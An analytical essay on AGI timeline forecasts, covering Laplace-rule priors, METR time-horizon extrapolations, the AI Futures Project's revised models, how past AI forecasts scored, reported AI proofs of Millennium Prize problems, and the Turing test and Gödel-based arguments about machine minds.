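Researchers began trying to build AGI in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting, so by 2026 they had failed for 70 years (n = 70). Laplace's original rule gives a first-year chance of 1/2, so b = 1. Over the next ten years (m = 10), the chance of no arrival is then 71/81, or 87.7%, and the chance that AGI arrives by 2036 is 12.3%.

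A first-year chance of 1/2 is far too high, since nobody in 1956 should have thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year. Davidson compared AGI with other things people had long tried to achieve, including ambitious technologies that a whole field was trying to build and proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range from 1/100 to 1/1,000 and favoured about 1/300. With a first-year chance of 1/300, b is 299, the chance that AGI does not arrive by 2036 is 369/379, and the chance that it does is only 2.6%.

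The starting year can matter as much as f. Someone might argue that serious attempts began only in 2012, when large neural networks started to succeed, which leaves just 14 years of failure. With f at 1/2, the chance of arrival within ten years rises from 12.3% to 40%. With f at 1/300, it rises only from 2.6% to 3.1%, because a person who expected the problem to be very hard learns little from either 14 or 70 years of failure.

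Counting calendar years also gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore tried other ways of counting attempts, such as by the amount of research done or computation used. Both have grown so quickly that a few recent years contain a large share of all attempts so far, and the next few will contain many more. He combined several of these versions to get a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

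The obvious objection to these figures is that they leave out the best evidence available, which is the progress from the chatbots of 1966 to those of 2026. Davidson accepted this and offered his figures as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence. They are still useful for showing how strong that evidence has to be. To go from 2.6% to a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, a person needs evidence about 37 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Someone who starts from 12.3% needs evidence only about seven times as likely. Supporters of early dates think recent improvements in AI are easily strong enough evidence in both cases, and they usually cite a chart from METR.

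### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, describes what a model can do by how long the same work takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds' work to many hours', and timed skilled people doing them. They then had each AI model attempt the tasks repeatedly and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

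P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time t, and s determines how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is 50%. With s at about 0.86, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 36% of 24-hour tasks, and it would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 2.4 hours. These are the times a skilled person would need, and the model itself may finish or fail in minutes.

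On METR's chart, the horizons of the best models have doubled at a fairly steady rate, so anyone can extend the line. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times as long, and reaching it takes log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings. The date then depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for 7.4 doublings | Date reached |
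|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 1.8 years | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026 | 2.5 years | Mid-2028 |
| 207 days | Close to METR's first estimate for the period since 2019 | 4.2 years | Spring 2030 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. Starting from 6 hours would move the middle date in the table four months later, and starting from 98 hours would move it a year earlier.

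METR warned that the task suite it used for Opus 4.6 had too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Only the first 0.4 of the 7.4 doublings falls below that length, so nearly all of the extrapolation is beyond what METR could then measure reliably. METR published an update in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that are estimated to take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now do tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes another 5.6 doublings, or about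 20 months, which again gives mid-2028.

The table also assumes that 50% success is good enough. An employer would be unlikely to keep an engineer who failed at half of their year-long projects. If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, it will reach 2,000 hours 2.3 doublings later than the 50% horizon does, or about nine months later at a four-month doubling time. Higher reliability would take longer still, and METR would need many more tasks to measure it.

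A more serious difficulty is that METR's original suite consists largely of work that a computer can grade, and companies can train models hard on that kind of work by rewarding correct answers. A computer can't grade much of what an experienced employee does in a year. Newsroom America reports that METR's update included some work of this sort. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A line fitted to gradable software tasks can't be used to predict when models will be able to do these things.

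### Benchmark hours and office hours

OpenAI and Google have published figures on the jobs their AI systems completed for staff, which can be compared with test results. The writer Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and found that the systems had an 80% success rate on jobs of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions, impossible requests and faulty tools. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is four hours. Extending METR's trend to the newest models gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

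METR had expected some of this gap, because it times generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the project may be as much as ten times faster. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast dates by about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time, but it wouldn't refute the trend. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the delay will be longer than 20 months. But the record covers only a few months at one company, and staff who see a model improve may give it harder jobs, which would hold down its success rate. Naam's figures are strong evidence against treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work, but weaker evidence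 about how fast AI is improving.

### From a trend to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a model in December 2025 meant to forecast a date from such trends. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

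The AI Futures Model works in four steps:

- It projects effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better software. If a new algorithm makes the same chips go twice as far, effective compute doubles.
- It links effective compute to something people can observe, originally METR's time horizon.
- The forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI would count as an automated coder, and the model finds the effective compute needed to reach it.
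- Repeated simulations draw the uncertain inputs from ranges and allow for AI speeding up its own development. The spread of arrival dates across the simulations is the forecast.

The horizon in the third step is a guess. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone makes his forecast date about six months earlier.

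Forecasters must also guess the shape of the trend. Some think each doubling will take less time than the one before, because a system that can plan for a month may already have most of the skills needed to plan for a year. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The 7.4 doublings in the table then take about 22 months instead of 30, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, however short it was at the start. The blogger titotal, in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025), showed that the group's earlier model had this weakness, so even drastic cuts to the starting horizon barely changed its date.

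By August 2026, AI Futures Project had conceded much of this, writing that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue growth to a level consistent with an automated coder. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

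An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track the uplift minus one and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is u today, D is the doubling time and U is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, then

time remaining = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The full model produces somewhat different dates because it also allows growth to speed up as AI takes over more of the work.

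The evidence for u is poor. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that AI made them four times as fast. The formula gives a date of spring 2030 if u is 1.04 and September 2027 if u is 4. The evidence for the doubling time is no better. Part of it is an apparent rise in uplift at Anthropic from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure is the median answer from thirty heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey.

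Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to about the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three. The group also admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose the numbers before looking at the results.

### The revisions

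Each author of the model publishes a personal forecast that starts from its output and then adjusts it. These are the median dates for an automated coder:

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

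Over eight months, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians each shifted earlier by about two years. In April they cited a faster trend in METR's data, strong results from new models and the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding business. In August most of their changes were to the method, and they described the shift in their dates as slight.

The authors again disagree more than their medians suggest. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, whereas Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. Both use the same model, but Lifland moves its dates later because it may contain undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also did this with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone when his own median was 2030. He thinks the later date now looks more accurate. For similar reasons,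 Halstead put the chance by January 2030 at 60% rather than the model's 70%.

The August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company slowing it down. The group's earlier documents implied the opposite, although the authors admit they had not thought much about it and some had ignored slowdowns all along. So the rows of the table are not strictly comparable, and a reader who expects regulation has reason to move all the recent dates later.

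In November 2026 the group changed its forecasts far more sharply. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI's own help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the chance of such a large effect by then had been less than 4%.

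This update concentrates on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the authors now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median had been about 2030. Since a company with such a system would hardly need human programmers, the authors must now also expect an automated coder by 2027.

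They reached this conclusion using several methods. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI performs gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. They also selected the earlier simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of these, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027.

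That last result deserves particular caution because the model had given the retained simulations a very low probability. They are the right ones to keep if the model was sound and events merely took an unlikely turn, but if the model was wrong, they may match November 2026 for the wrong reasons and be no guide to 2027. The group looked for the source of its error but reached no firm conclusion. The forecast dates also moved later when the group required the simulations to match a second estimate, for May 2026.

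Outsiders also can't check the main evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's published report, saying it would help competitors. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up, so it is unclear how much of it AI caused. If spending is responsible, progress may not keep accelerating, because spending can't grow at this rate for long.

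Others found the same report persuasive, but not all of them went as far. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Her 2020 calculation had put a lesser milestone around 2050. Mowshowitz agrees with moving forecasts earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He adds that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can change the date dramatically. His response seems the most sensible, because METR's finding is a good reason to move a forecast earlier, but an estimate this uncertain, from one company, doesn't justify much confidence in a particular year.

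### Why an automated coder is not AGI

A company could reach the automated-coder milestone while still needing people for almost everything except code. Even in AI research, somebody has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. The AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste" and models it separately from coding. METR's staff were judging a similar skill when they found no use for any of the tests that models designed. Outside research, a system that writes flawless software might still be unable to run a hospital department or argue a case in court.

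The group's equivalent of AGI, top-expert-dominating AI, has to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's December 2025 forecasts, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone came about a year after his median for the automated coder, while Lifland's gap was about three years. The gaps differ mostly because the two men expect automated coding to speed up the remaining research by different amounts. Halstead sets a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for steps that can't be sped up.

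In November 2026 the authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's much-quoted median of 2030 is therefore out of date. But the new forecast depends on coding trends continuing, automated researchers following quickly, and their abilities extending to every other kind of expert work. METR's measurements are mostly relevant to the coding trends.

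## How dated forecasts have scored against events

Nearly all the AGI dates people have published since 2022 are still in the future. But the same people forecast nearer events, such as test scores and company revenues, and many of those forecasts can now be checked.

### What a nearer test can show

Calculating a date for AGI requires estimates of how far AI still has to go, d, and how fast it is improving, v. The expected wait is d/v. Forecasts of next year's scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, depend mostly on v. If AI turned out to be improving 1.5 times as fast as a forecaster had thought, an expected wait of 20 years would fall to about 13.

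Benchmark scores help much less with d. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree mainly about how much a better benchmark score means. Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Two people who disagree in this way could make identical forecasts for every benchmark, and so score equally well, but still forecast AGI decades apart.

### The persuasion tournament

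By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament had known outcomes. One asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Three other questions concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

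| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four questions are far from independent, because a single mistaken belief about the speed of progress would cause all four misses. Multiplying the ratios between the columns gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the questions as independent. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

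The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the misses. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules tend to do well.

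The organizers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust. They found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Those estimates are not AGI dates, but the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to pick an AGI forecaster by their benchmark scores.

In most other tests from the period, forecasters also underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, who collected benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and were still doing so in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved. Metaculus forecasters and Steinhardt himself did best. However, an analysis for Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users had underestimated benchmark progress in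 a tournament with cash prizes.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 narrower milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey with events after ChatGPT's release and judged that, overall, researchers had got the pace "just right". The next survey, in mid-2022, did worse on some of these milestones. Researchers thought AI was still years from writing a good high-school history essay, but ChatGPT was writing them within months.

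### The 2025 survey

The website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited largely through its newsletter and social media, to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
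| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; skilled human = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

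Epoch AI's conclusion that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks is a little generous. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. Many forecasters also had an advantage on FrontierMath, because OpenAI's model o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, and 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after that. For them, a forecast of 40% meant predicting a rise of 16 points instead of 38.

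The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. By contrast, unusually enthusiastic forecasters expected public concern about AI to rise much more than it did.

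The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The inference is naive because respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 scored just as well, so the same reasoning would show that AI is on track for their later dates too.

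The project's staff did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, though each did worst on a benchmark where he had overestimated progress. Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept his entry anonymous.

### The expert panel and Benjamin Todd's comparison

In the spring of 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That result exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two.

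Later results almost certainly passed all three. The 50% horizon had reached about a working week by November. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of that, it is now around eight hours, which the median expert had not expected until 2030.

The panel was also too cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. One reader commented that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three in total. The experts did underestimate the models, but with so few problems in the set, a difference of a few solutions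 made their error look larger.

Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, compiled many such results in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most over the previous 18 months, and that researchers had underestimated it less. He found company heads slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

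Todd is an interested party. He argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and he sits on the panel whose forecasts he scores. He also chose which questions to compare and included his own answers. But he does report his misses. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and the best model reached 94% by September. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within the range he gave and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

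His main figures are mostly accurate. His FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's. His 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro on the same date is well above the institute's 33%, but both figures exceed the experts' forecast. He says that most panelists expected a three-hour horizon by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. The institute reports slightly higher forecasts from the experts and superforecasters and dates the result to May.

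The horizon forecasts also don't fit his ranking. The superforecasters had a slightly higher median than the experts and expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner. Superforecasters clearly did worst in the 2022 tournament, but they may no longer do worst.

Todd also reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. He blames his own errors largely on caution. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

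### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem. Their examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027.

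In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. The system concluded that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

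Mathematicians have not fully accepted the claim. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted that the result was controversial. In early December, Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* cited a BBC report that researchers still had less confidence in the claim than in a later AI-assisted proof, and that some accused OpenAI of understating how much it relied on earlier work.

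There is also a dispute about which problem OpenAI solved. Its proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that, according to OpenAI, the proof satisfies two of the statements in the Clay Institute's official formulation. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed an AI-assisted proof of that version in November, but had not released the calculation it depends on.

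Alpöge's other announcement that day is much stronger evidence. Working with Claude, he had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and another of the seven problems. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library of proofs, certified the proof as correct the next day. They ran several independent checking programs and confirmed that it proves the actual Riemann hypothesis.

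The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so the award will not settle any forecast before late 2028. Nobody yet fully understands the proof, but a forecaster only needs to know whether it is correct.

On a stricter reading, the survey's milestone requires AI to work without human help, and this proof could be said to fall short. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, after which Claude went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Even so, 2054 would be hard to defend. A forecast with a median 29 years away, and the same chance of success each year, gives only about a 5% chance of success within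 two years.

Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that people have solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted something like this, in July 2025. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts that were too fast

Company heads have missed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Four had failed:

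- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's, from 2016, that AI would outdo radiologists within five years

The only correct prediction was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The site is anonymous, uses AI models to check its verdicts and selects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general.

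Some of the grading is also debatable. Hinton said AI would do better than radiologists, and the site marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether AI does better than they do. The verdicts against Musk and Amodei are easier to accept because both predicted what AI would be doing by a certain date.

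Todd found that predicted waits of six months turned into six to 18 months, which implies that the waits company heads predict should be multiplied by one to three. If that also held for longer forecasts, Demis Hassabis's date of 2029 or 2030 would become a range from 2029 to the late 2030s. Nobody has shown that it holds, and a short delay to a nearly finished product may have little in common with a delay to AGI.

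*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, though its error was smaller. The AI Futures Project has estimated that actual progress was 65% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. An event that the scenario placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would arrive in spring 2028 at 90% of the predicted pace and in spring 2029 at 65%. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, since most others underestimated the pace of progress by much more.

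The scenario underestimated how fast revenue would grow. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic, according to Todd, was earning about $65 billion. Any single percentage for the scenario's pace therefore averages measures that moved at very different speeds. The people who calculated the percentage also wrote the scenario, and the percentage covers only its early part. The scenario's most dramatic predictions, that AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, have not yet been tested.

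### From benchmarks to AGI dates

If forecasters underestimated benchmark progress, they may also have predicted AGI too late. The first error is stronger evidence of the second if the benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. A score can rise quickly because AI is becoming more capable in general, or because the test was easier for machines than people thought.

Mathematics best supports the first explanation. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. AI systems began producing new ideas within months of mastering such problems. But mathematics favours AI because proofs, like METR's software tasks, can be graded automatically, in this case by a program such as Lean. Epoch AI warns that RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure research ability, also has tidy problems with quick feedback, unlike real AI research.

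The wider economy shows less sign of rapid change. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. AI revenue grew much faster than they expected, but $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of the American economy, so revenue could double several times before it showed much in national statistics. Because adoption can lag far behind ability, the lack of an effect on jobs is only weak evidence that AGI is far away, although it does count against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026.

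The maths forecast shows why an AGI date can't simply be corrected by the size of a benchmark error. In the same December 2024 survey, researchers put HLMI at 2042, twelve years before they expected AI to solve a major open problem. AI has now helped to solve one, but HLMI has yet to arrive. The researchers misjudged which tasks would be hard for AI as well as how fast it would improve. Their mistake about speed is a reason to expect HLMI before 2042, but the one about difficulty is a reason to doubt the date in both directions, because AI may still be unable to do some ordinary job they thought easy long after it has proved famous theorems.

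## The dispute over whether machines can think, and its effect on forecasts

Some researchers think AGI will never arrive, and others think it already has. Neither opinion fits a survey that asks for a year. Both depend on a much older argument about whether machines can think and what would count as evidence that they do. Part of that argument is about performance, and if machines can never do what people do, the forecasts are wrong. The rest is about understanding, and forecasts of what machines will do could all come true even if the machines understand nothing.

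### Turing's test

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, and *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. In the version most people now use, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

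Typing hides the machine's looks and voice, and the interrogator can ask about anything from chess to poetry. Turing admitted that the game is hard on machines. A man pretending to be a machine would be exposed by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail because it thinks differently from a person. Failing the test therefore proves little, and Turing was interested in what passing would show.

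Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Many home computers had that much storage (125 megabytes) by then, but nobody had a program that could do it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests with two hidden participants. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Turing's date was about 25 years too early, and his storage estimate was too low. Llama's 405 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 binary digits each, take up about 6,500 times the storage he predicted.

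The 30% pass mark in Turing's forecast was also rather low. In Jones and Bergen's study, ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns a person's statements back into questions, fooled interrogators 23% of the time.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a deeper problem for the Turing test in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up its next line. It would pass without being intelligent. Nobody could build it, since there are far more such conversations than atoms in the universe, but it only has to be conceivable to show that talking well and being intelligent are different things. In practice, a machine small enough to exist has to produce its answers in a cleverer way, so passing a long and searching test is still good evidence of ability.

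Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People now speak that way, but others still contradict them. In The New World, the science writer Philip Ball dismisses claims that language models think like humans, and reports that the AI ethicist Shannon Vallor considers AGI a meaningless concept.

### Gödel's theorem

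The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove that minds are not machines. His argument concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems. A computer that prints out mathematical statements amounts to such a system. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic has a sentence G equivalent to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. Because the system is consistent, it can't prove G, which means that G is true.

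In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) concluded that for every consistent machine there is a truth that people can see but the machine cannot produce, so no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. He reported that almost every mathematical logician he had asked admitted to similar thoughts but hesitated to commit to them.

Turing had already answered a version of this objection that drew on his own proof that every computer has questions it cannot answer. He pointed out that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits. He also noted that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, and another might answer it correctly.

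The philosopher Hilary Putnam made what is probably the most damaging reply in 1960. A person can prove that if the system is consistent, then G is true, but the system can prove that too. To assert G itself, the person has to know that the system is consistent. That may be possible for a short list of axioms, but it is hardly possible for a program as complicated as a mathematician's brain.

Real programs needn't be consistent. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Lucas's argument tacitly assumes a program running on an actual computer is more like a perfect logician than like a human being. People contradict themselves and carry on reasoning. As Turing noted, a program that draws general conclusions from limited evidence will also sometimes be wrong, even if its hardware works perfectly.

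Gödel himself was more cautious and thought his theorems showed only that either no machine can reproduce the mind's mathematical powers or there are mathematical questions that no one can ever settle. The second possibility would mean that people, like machines, have limits on what they can prove.

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). That book contains two separate versions, according to Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, who found the neglected second one more interesting. It asks what would follow if I knew that I was a particular machine:

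- Suppose that all my mathematical reasoning is the output of a formal system F.
- I trust my reasoning, so I conclude that F proves only truths. The same goes for F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F.
- It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and I have just worked this out.
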